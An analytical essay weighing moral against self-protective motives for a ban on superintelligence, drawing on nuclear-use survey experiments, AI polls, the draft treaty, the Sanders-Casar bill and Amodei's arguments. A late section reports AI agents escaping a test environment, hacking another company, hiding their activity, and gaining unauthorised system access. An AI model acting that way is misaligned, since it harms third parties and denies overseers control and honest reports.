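Press and colleagues found that people who still opposed the nuclear strike seemed to do so mainly because the precedent might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, rather than on principle. On this evidence, much of what looks like a taboo is fear that other states will use nuclear weapons. That fear can be a good reason for restraint, but it would stop being one if people came to believe that other states would use the weapons anyway.

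### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

Sagan and Valentino posed a harder choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They wrote a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and the United States went to war. The president could march on Tehran, in which case about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. In one version a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, in another it would kill 2 million, and in a third a conventional attack would kill 100,000.

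About 60% of respondents said they would approve of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. Fewer preferred it to the invasion. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that most people preferred the smaller strike to the invasion, but the larger one lost narrowly. The gap between approval and preference suggests that some people will support a decision the president has already made, even if they would have chosen differently.

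YouGov surveyed only 620 people, according to Truthout. If the researchers divided them evenly among the four versions of the story, including one described below, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The experiment can show that support was widespread, but not exactly how much it fell as deaths rose.

Neither theory easily explains why the approval rate did not change. A taboo would have led people to reject both nuclear strikes, while concern for lives should have lowered approval of the second, which killed twenty times as many people. Retribution may explain part of the result. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear attack thought the Iranian people shared the blame because they had not overthrown their government.

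In the fourth version, the president could also accept a peace that left Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as a spiritual figure without political power. This would have saved both the soldiers and the civilians, yet only 41.1% chose it, while 40.3% still chose the nuclear strike. Those who chose the strike seem to have been acting on a moral belief that the guilty deserve punishment. Moral conviction can therefore weaken a prohibition as well as support it, especially when people think the other side did wrong first.

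Abstract questions produce very different answers. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said that another nuclear strike on a civilian area should never be legal. Some people may sincerely hold this view but abandon it when they picture American soldiers dying.

### Replies and later experiments

Critics objected that these scenarios made nuclear strikes look too attractive. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, complain that researchers had used invented stories without real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. Others changed the information that respondents received. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, review several of these studies:

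- Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians, and support for heavy bombing of the Iranian city fell.
- Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells described the aftermath of a nuclear explosion vividly, which reduced both preference for a strike and approval of it.
- David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea among Americans, South Koreans and Japanese, even in retaliation for a nuclear attack.

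Carpenter and Montgomery's result is the best evidence for a moral motive, because they reminded respondents of a rule without mentioning any new danger. Koch and Wells's result is harder to interpret, since a description of burned bodies may arouse pity for the victims or fear of becoming one. South Koreans and Japanese also had a self-protective reason to oppose a nuclear war nearby.

However, some later evidence supports the original results. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. People there generally preferred conventional weapons but accepted nuclear ones when they worked better, though support fell as civilian deaths rose.

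*Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, describes a 2025 experiment in which Sagan and Valentino set hawkish and dovish arguments directly against each other. This is a fairer test than a reminder that nobody contradicts, because people in a real crisis would hear arguments from both sides.

Together, the experiments suggest that many people have a moral aversion to nuclear weapons and that reminders can strengthen it, but that a military advantage can outweigh it for much of the public.

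### People who see an issue as moral

The nuclear experiments measure how easily an average person gives up a prohibition. Averages can hide a minority who would never give it up, and such minorities can matter a great deal, as the British abolitionists did. The psychologist Linda Skitka identifies them by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral convictions. Two people can hold equally strong opinions about an issue even if one sees it as a matter of right and wrong and the other as a matter of practical consequences.

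In a 2005 study, *Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found that people with a strong moral conviction about an issue wanted to keep more distance from those who disagreed. When the researchers grouped people with opposing moral views together, they had trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling their disagreement. The political scientist Timothy Ryan found in *No Compromise* (2017) that people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, thought worse of politicians who made them and sometimes gave up money to avoid them. This was true of both economic and social issues.

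These attitudes could help keep a ban in place. Voters who refuse to weigh gains against principles won't change their minds because a rival has pulled ahead or a company has promised a cure for cancer. If there are enough of them, a government that breaks the ban will lose support at home, even if no foreign state can punish it.

But the same voters could make the ban harder to negotiate. Someone who thought making CFCs was a sin would have struggled to accept the extra years the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries to phase them out. The early agreement on trafficking broke up in a dispute over prostitution in which both sides took moral positions.

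Offering payments may increase opposition from people with moral objections. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues published a survey experiment with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Among people who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a proposed peace deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced both. If this holds for AI, an agreement to share the technology's benefits might attract states that fear being left behind but offend campaigners who think nobody should build it.

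Skitka and Ryan studied mostly Americans and domestic politics, and diplomats may be more flexible than voters. But diplomats still need someone at home to ratify what they sign.

### Polls on banning superintelligence

The polls on AI come mainly from organisations with a position to defend. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, published its survey as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Control AI, a British group with similar aims, commissioned a YouGov poll that *Time* magazine reported in early 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most American voters favour safety measures over an outright ban, and its online companion, *The AI Safety Majority*, gives the results of its forced-choice questions. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that favours regulation, includes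 an Ipsos poll in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

| Sponsor or source | Who answered | What they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control AI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% |
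| Future of Life Institute | The same | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Public Citizen | Americans, March 2026 (Ipsos) | Slowing the development of AI | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | A temporary ban, when the alternative was no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | A ban on more powerful systems, when the alternative was safety standards | 21% |

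In most of these polls about three in five respondents support a ban, but in the last only one in five do. Much of the difference comes from the alternatives each poll offered. A respondent who wants no superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe counts towards the Future of Life Institute's 64%. If offered a choice between safety standards and a ban, the same person might well choose the standards and be counted against a ban. Both results can be accurate, but campaigners on either side can quote the one they prefer.

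None of the questions in the table mentions a rival. The nuclear experiments suggest that this omission matters, because people who would otherwise have rejected a strike accepted it when restraint had drawbacks. A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition, came closer to the real choice. About four in five Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, but about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A government could satisfy both wishes only while its rivals stayed behind, so the poll can't show which one Americans would put first if China were ahead.

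Two YouGov polls also cast doubt on the idea that fear of catastrophe has been rising steadily. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a March 2025 poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, only 37% of Americans were concerned about this. Differences in wording could explain the drop, but the two polls don't show an increase.

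### Objections on principle and objections to consequences

The Future of Life Institute's poll nearly separates moral from self-protective supporters in its question on "expert-level" AI, a step below superhuman AI. Forty percent of respondents wanted to halt development until the technology was proven safe and controllable, and 17% thought it should never exist. The 40% would accept the technology once it was safe, so their motive is mainly self-protective. Some of the 17% may object on principle, though others may doubt that anyone could prove it safe. Among people who wanted to stop expert-level AI, self-protective supporters therefore seem to outnumber moral ones by more than two to one.

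The poll also asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. The most popular reasons were human extinction, the weakening or replacement of humans, and the concentration of power. Extinction is a shared harm. Concentration of power is closer to fear of others' use, since whoever controls the system would gain at everyone else's expense. The weakening of humanity is harder to classify, because a person may fear the practical results of depending on machines, or may think that people ought to run their own affairs even if machines would do it better.

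Other surveys mix the two motives. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* measured support for "banning advanced AI technologies" by averaging answers to three questions. One was about AI smarter than humans, another about data centres that could train it, and the third about "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose work inspired these items, had called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness because the machines might suffer. That moral reason would apply even if the machines were harmless to people. A high average could therefore come from fear of intelligent machines, concern for sentient ones or both.

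In a 2023 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 63% supported banning smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI. Respondents may have had moral reasons for supporting the ban on sentient AI, but some probably found a sentient machine frightening.

Research on genetically modified food provides a better question. In a survey that Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published in 2016, 64% of Americans opposed genetically modified food, and 71% of those opponents said it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. They appeared to object morally to something that most campaigners discussed as a health risk. Edward Royzman and his colleagues replied in 2017 that fear predicted this absolute opposition better than disgust did. People who say that no benefit could change their minds may therefore still be afraid, and may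 not accept a survey's premise that the risk is small. Pollsters could ask the same question about superintelligence, but they would have the same difficulty telling moral objections from fear.

Campaigners can also influence which motive people have. Rabia Kodapanakkal, Mark Brandt and their colleagues (2022) showed more than 4,700 Americans messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments and practical ones, such as cost, both increased opposition. But the moral arguments also made people less willing to compromise and more likely to see the issue as a moral one, while the practical arguments made them less likely to see it that way. A campaign could therefore win the same level of support with either kind of argument, but moral arguments could leave its government with much less room to negotiate.

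Warnings of extinction have a more limited effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested news headlines about AI on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but they were still more concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiment did not compare extinction warnings with moral or religious arguments, so it does not show which would build more durable support for a ban.

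### Polling in China

A ban would also need support in China, where the public seems much less worried. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about AI products in general, so people who like translation programs but fear superintelligence could have given the same answer.

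A 2023 online survey is closer to the subject. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the idea. Just over a quarter supported such a pause, while about nine in ten supported a framework for ethics, safety and governance. As in the American forced choices, rules were far more popular than a halt. But the survey is old, and its sample was small and unrepresentative. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

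### From public opinion to government policy

Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to restrain a president considering a nuclear strike. But officials' belief that the public cares can influence them even if the public is indifferent. Smetana and colleagues tested this with British members of parliament and with American and British officials in policy jobs, who imagined advising their national leader. In one scenario, Iran attacked military bases with nerve agents and killed thousands of soldiers and civilians. Some participants read that public support for a nuclear response was high, and others that it was low. Reading that support was high made all three groups more willing to recommend a nuclear strike and more likely to expect one.

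Public opinion had a weaker effect when North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. In that case, it influenced British officials but had no detectable effect on the American officials or the members of parliament. This suggests a risk for an AI ban that depends on voters' moral feelings, because politicians may pay less attention to voters once a rival has started to build superintelligence.

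In their third scenario, participants found an Indian threat to use nuclear weapons against Pakistan more credible when they read that the Indian public supported it. Public support might also make a promise of restraint more credible, though the experiment did not test promises. This would matter most where a ban depends on trust. But while Chinese officials can read dozens of American polls on AI, American officials have very little evidence of whether the Chinese public would want its government to keep such a promise, or could make it do so.

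## Which motives stand behind the proposed superintelligence ban

Most polls don't show why people would support a ban on superintelligence, but the proposals give reasons, and so do the politicians, scientists and company heads who argue about them. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, as Levine warned about drug laws. The terms of a proposal are better evidence, especially the conditions for ending the ban. People who would lift it as soon as superintelligence became safe are mainly trying to protect themselves, whatever moral language they use.

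### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

The condition about scientific consensus is self-protective because it ties the ban to a danger that would be gone once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. British abolitionists, whose objection was moral, would not have offered to restore the slave trade once experts had made the ships safer.

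Public buy-in is closer to a moral condition. Even after the danger had passed, the ban would stay in force until the public agreed to end it, which implies that a company has no right to transform everyone's life without asking. But voters could refuse from any motive, including fear for their jobs. It is also unclear whether an American majority would be enough or whether people everywhere would have a say.

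The sentence calling for the ban gives no reason for it. The institute's introduction lists several worries, including economic displacement, lost freedoms, the erosion of dignity, national security and human extinction. These worries cover all three motives. Extinction would be a shared harm, threats to freedom and national security fit the fear of how others would use superintelligence, and the erosion of dignity is a moral concern. Economic displacement is harder to place, because it would hurt workers and enrich owners in the same country.

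A ban with no stated reason is easy to sign because people can support it for different reasons, as governments did with the UN resolutions on trafficking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signatories named by the Future of Life Institute include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

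### A draft treaty to prevent extinction

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much more specific about its motive. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about AI, wrote it and modelled it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble opens with the devastation of nuclear war. The draft's preamble begins with alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people", and has nothing like the Biological Weapons Convention's phrase about the conscience of mankind.

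The draft would forbid anyone to train an AI system using more than 10^24 computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. The researchers chose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Parties would also restrict research on better training methods. Such research reduces the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. The researchers say restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence.

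The ban's proponents expect it to end eventually, though perhaps only after decades. Conditions for lifting it could include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and strong controls against misuse. Someone who thought superintelligence was wrong in itself would find these conditions too weak.

The researchers cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning something that doesn't exist yet. That ban was mainly moral. The Red Cross campaigned against the lasers because it thought blinding soldiers for life was cruel, though an army that used them might have gained an advantage.

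Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI, argues that no state has an interest in an AI it can't control. If he is right, governments could agree to a treaty without sharing moral views, because a dictator has as much to lose as an elected leader. But the argument would persuade only governments that expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable.

The draft seems to allow for leaders who aren't sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. It says that leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. Building it would tempt only leaders who thought that they might control the result, or that their own programme would be safer than a rival's.

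### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill they introduced on 23 September instead covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Under the earlier definition, the permanent ban would probably have covered AGI too.

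The definition covers the danger of destroying or disempowering humanity, but its other part describes only an ability. The law would therefore forbid a system that was smarter than people even if it were provably harmless. The ban is also permanent, unlike those in the Statement and the draft treaty. These terms look like those of a moral prohibition, which stays in force after the danger has passed.

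The sponsors argue almost entirely that superintelligence is dangerous. Sanders calls AI an existential threat and compares developing it to racing towards a cliff. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. The sponsors may simply expect that superintelligence will never be safe. If they turn out to be wrong, a later Congress could repeal the law.

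The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set rules. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that one listed trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate such research. If so, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use because they might lead to something worse.

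Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Severity alone doesn't reveal a motive, since Britain and the United States both once made slave trading a capital crime. The comparison with nuclear weapons is more informative, because American law forbids private citizens to make them while the government keeps thousands of its own. That rule limits who may have a dangerous thing, which fits fear of others' use. Casar wants a broader rule, under which "no one, anywhere" builds AI too powerful for humans to control.

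Sanders made a similar comparison in an interview with the Associated Press, saying that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that protected humanity (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons afterwards. The Montreal Protocol, which Reagan's government also signed, is a closer match for the danger Sanders describes, but arms control is probably more familiar to voters.

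The sponsors also object to the people building AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" and quotes Sanders as saying that people throughout the world must determine humanity's future. This objection is partly a fear of how others would use superintelligence. It is also a moral claim, much like the Statement's condition of public buy-in, that the builders have no right to make this decision alone, even if they are benevolent and their machine is perfectly safe.

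Casar raised both fears when he introduced the bill, warning that superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", according to a press release that the Orlando Advocate reposted. The wrong humans would use the system for their own benefit, while a rogue AI would endanger its owners too. A supporter who worries only about who controls superintelligence might therefore accept it if the right people built it.

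### Objections that don't depend on danger

Religious writers come closest to an objection that would still hold if superintelligence were proven safe. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI. They warned that people who look to AI for meaning may make it a substitute for God, and called this idolatry, an objection that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. But the note criticises an attitude towards machines and does not call for a ban on superintelligence.

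Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He took his name partly from Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with an encyclical, a formal papal letter, on workers' rights. Leo XIV has since written an encyclical that deals with AI. The comparison with industry suggests reform more than prohibition, since Leo XIII wanted factory owners to treat workers justly, not to abolish factories. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, went further and signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

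The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 combines humanist and protective concerns. It repeats the Statement's two conditions for superintelligence and asks governments to keep humans in charge, prevent concentrations of power and protect human relationships. Some of its supporters think a life managed by machines would be a poor one, however long and comfortable it was. Their objection is moral if they would oppose such a life even for people who wanted it.

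These arguments are sincere, but the proposed laws make little use of them. The moral element in the draft treaty and the bill is mostly a claim about consent, that it would be wrong to gamble with the lives of eight billion people who never agreed to the risk. If there were no risk, this objection would disappear. Some abolitionists feared divine punishment only because they thought the slave trade was a sin. In the proposed laws, the order is reversed, and building superintelligence is wrong largely because it is dangerous.

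The ban is therefore mainly self-protective. The chief motive for it is fear of shared harm, followed by fear of powerful owners and then a moral claim about consent.

### Amodei's case against a pause

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also fears losing control of AI but opposes a ban. In September, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In a second essay on 30 November, he disclosed a delay in training and called for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

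Dario Amodei still rejects a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes it because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

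Given that promise, his disagreement with the draft treaty is largely a factual one about whether superintelligence can be controlled. The treaty is based on the view that nobody knows how to do this, so it doesn't much matter who builds it. He thinks a careful company probably can control it, and therefore that the choice of builder matters a great deal.

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). He would protect that lead by refusing to sell China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The people who wrote the draft treaty estimated in 2025 that an American pause would use up the lead in about six months. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the danger very small would take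 many years of slower development. He concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, and wants it to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei are closer than their essays suggest, because neither holds a moral conviction that would keep a state from building superintelligence even if its rival were building it.

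In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. He argues that if AI may soon escape human control, we can't assume that the winner of the race would still control it. The contradiction is only partial, because a person can think control likely but uncertain. Someone who put the chance of control at 80% could reasonably fear both a Chinese victory and a disaster for everyone. Which fear should decide the policy depends on that estimate and on how much worse they think extinction would be than defeat.

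Amodei has moral objections to some uses of AI. In January 2026 he called mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a government against its own people entirely illegitimate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But he thinks democracies may use similar tools against hostile autocracies. So his moral objections concern who uses AI and for what, and they give him another reason to want democracies to build it first.

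Amodei also has a commercial interest. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance before stock market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A ban on the most advanced systems would threaten their business, while a slowdown that also bound their competitors might not. DuPont likewise preferred international limits on CFCs to rules that bound only American companies. This interest is a reason to check Amodei's argument against the views of people with less money at stake, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

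### The cost of giving up the benefits

Other critics argue that a ban would sacrifice AI's potential benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake and said that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. ITIF (2026) published his statement on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

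The case against a ban is moral as well as economic. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If superintelligence would cure diseases sooner, a ban would let people die who could have been saved, and they would have had no say in it. The draft treaty acknowledges that it would forgo some benefits. Casar says that his bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes that the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. The dispute is over how much of the benefit people could get from systems short of superintelligence, which nobody yet knows.

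In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, proposed countering the concentration of power by giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" instead of letting a few institutions direct it. If the danger came only from oligarchs, this might be better than a ban. But that depends on people being able to control these systems. If they couldn't, wider distribution would only create more places where something could go wrong.

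### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as promising to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He also said in the speech that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" sounded fake. He may therefore have meant AI in general, so his words are weak evidence that he wants the kind of system the bill would ban. But they do show that he regards AI as a prize that the winner will control.

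Trump also condemned what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. This objection to outside authority would apply to a treaty even if he accepted that the danger was real.

His government has taken some precautions. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he created a voluntary process for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. He later announced plans for an AI Force and an official to lead federal policy. These measures are consistent with a belief that AI is risky but controllable.

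Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposed slowdown an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and keep China out of global AI governance, as the commentator Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper does not set policy, but its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei tied the slowdown to America's lead and to denying China chips, which amounts to asking China to stay behind. China objected to the 1963 nuclear test ban in similar terms.

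Chinese officials have also recognised the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework whose list of future risks includes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize power from humans. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Axios reported that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. These are signs that Beijing takes the risk seriously, but they fall well short of support for a ban.

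### Who would be hurt by a lone violation

The people in this dispute disagree about whom a state would hurt if it alone broke a ban on superintelligence, and their motives differ accordingly.

| Belief about superintelligence | Whom a lone violation would hurt | Reason to want a ban | Likely response if a rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could control it | Everyone, including the builder | Fear of shared harm | Try to stop the rival, since winning the race would not help |
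| Whoever builds it will control it | The builder's rivals | Fear of others' use | Try to build it first |
| Only a careful builder could control it | Everyone, if the builder is careless | Fear of other states' programmes | Hurry, if it thinks itself careful |
| It is wrong to build it, even if it is safe | People whose rights or dignity it violates | Moral | Refuse to build, if the conviction is strong enough |

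The draft treaty rests on the belief that nobody could control superintelligence. Trump talks as if whoever wins the race will control it, and Global Times seems to assume the same when it complains about American hegemony. Amodei comes closest to the belief that control depends on how careful the builder is. Sanders and Casar appeal to several of these beliefs.

A government that expects to control superintelligence is also trying to protect itself. It fears a rival's programme and sees building first as the best defence. Fear can therefore push governments towards a ban or a race, depending on whether they believe they can control superintelligence. A campaign that only made them more afraid of AI could make the race worse, because a more powerful technology is also more frightening in an enemy's hands.

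Which kind of ban this would be depends on why governments sign it, since the treaty's text would be the same either way. Its supporters propose it because they fear shared harm. But if governments signed it while still expecting to control superintelligence, it would work like a ban based on fear of others' use, and they would be tempted to cheat, as the Soviet Union was under the Biological Weapons Convention.

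### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

Several AI systems escaped their developers' restrictions in 2026. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to help them complete their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta acknowledged a similar incident.

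Sanders and Casar cite the incidents as grounds for the bill, and ten House members from both parties mentioned escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up oversight bills. Amodei said the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors had convinced him to call for a slowdown. He pointed out that the attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he thinks a more powerful swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

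Employees of AI companies have also endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The incidents are ambiguous evidence of shared harm, though. They show that developers can lose control of their systems, which supports the belief behind the ban. But the direct victims were mostly other organisations, and the developers recovered control. An official could reasonably conclude that companies need better security, much as Soviet officials moved the work instead of stopping it after the plague deaths of 1937. Romero observes that people can blame the hacks either on an uncontrollable technology or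 on ordinary negligence.

The leaders who would have to agree to a ban seem to have reacted in much the same way. Trump's voluntary testing process began before the July attack, so the attack can't explain it. His later plans might be partly a response to the incidents, but he gave his speech about winning two months after the attack. The incident channel with China is the best evidence of some change, since governments would have little use for one unless they thought an accident in one country could hurt the other. It would help them manage such accidents while both kept building.

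After the *Lucky Dragon* incident, the nuclear powers took nine years to agree on limits to testing. A warning can change public opinion long before it changes what governments think they need for their security. AI may leave governments much less time to agree. According to *Reason*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

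### Whether moral arguments would help

The best reason to include moral arguments in the campaign is that they could reach people who doubt the forecasts. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still object to a few companies deciding everyone's future. In the worked example, fear alone could not stop the less worried state from building, but adding a moral objection did.

These motives already help bring together people who agree on little else. Sanders and Bannon have both opposed new data centres, and in September they attended the same conference on AI. A socialist may object to oligarchs, and a religious conservative may object to machines that replace people made in God's image. Each can support the ban for his own reason, as long as its text requires neither belief.

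Campaigners risk losing support when they want everyone to accept the same moral reason for a ban. Calling company heads oligarchs may please Sanders's supporters, but it could put off business leaders such as Wozniak and Richard Branson, who both signed the Statement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He didn't say that their language was the problem. The bill would also create a new government department and send people to prison, so the language can't be the only reason for its narrower support.

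Amodei made a stronger version of this complaint in January 2026. He wrote that some people had talked about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and he blamed them for a backlash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this account false and unhelpful, and accused Amodei of using the label to dismiss people more worried than he was. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter, but the studies of moralised attitudes suggest that each may be partly right, since moral arguments can win support but also make supporters less willing to compromise.

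Moral arguments for the ban would also meet moral opposition. The slave trade's defenders appealed mostly to wealth and national power, but opponents of this ban can speak for patients waiting for a cure and for citizens who fear living under a foreign dictatorship. A campaign based on conscience would have to persuade people that these claims matter less than consent or human dignity. The argument from shared harm is simpler because extinction would kill everyone, including the patients and the dictators.

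The choice of moral argument matters most in dealing with China. An argument that only democracies may be trusted with superintelligence gives Beijing a reason to build its own. An argument based on public buy-in is awkward too, because the Chinese government doesn't let its public overrule it on such questions. Keeping humans in charge of machines may be an easier principle to share. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. Both countries would give up far more by forgoing superintelligence, at least in the view of a government that expects to control it.
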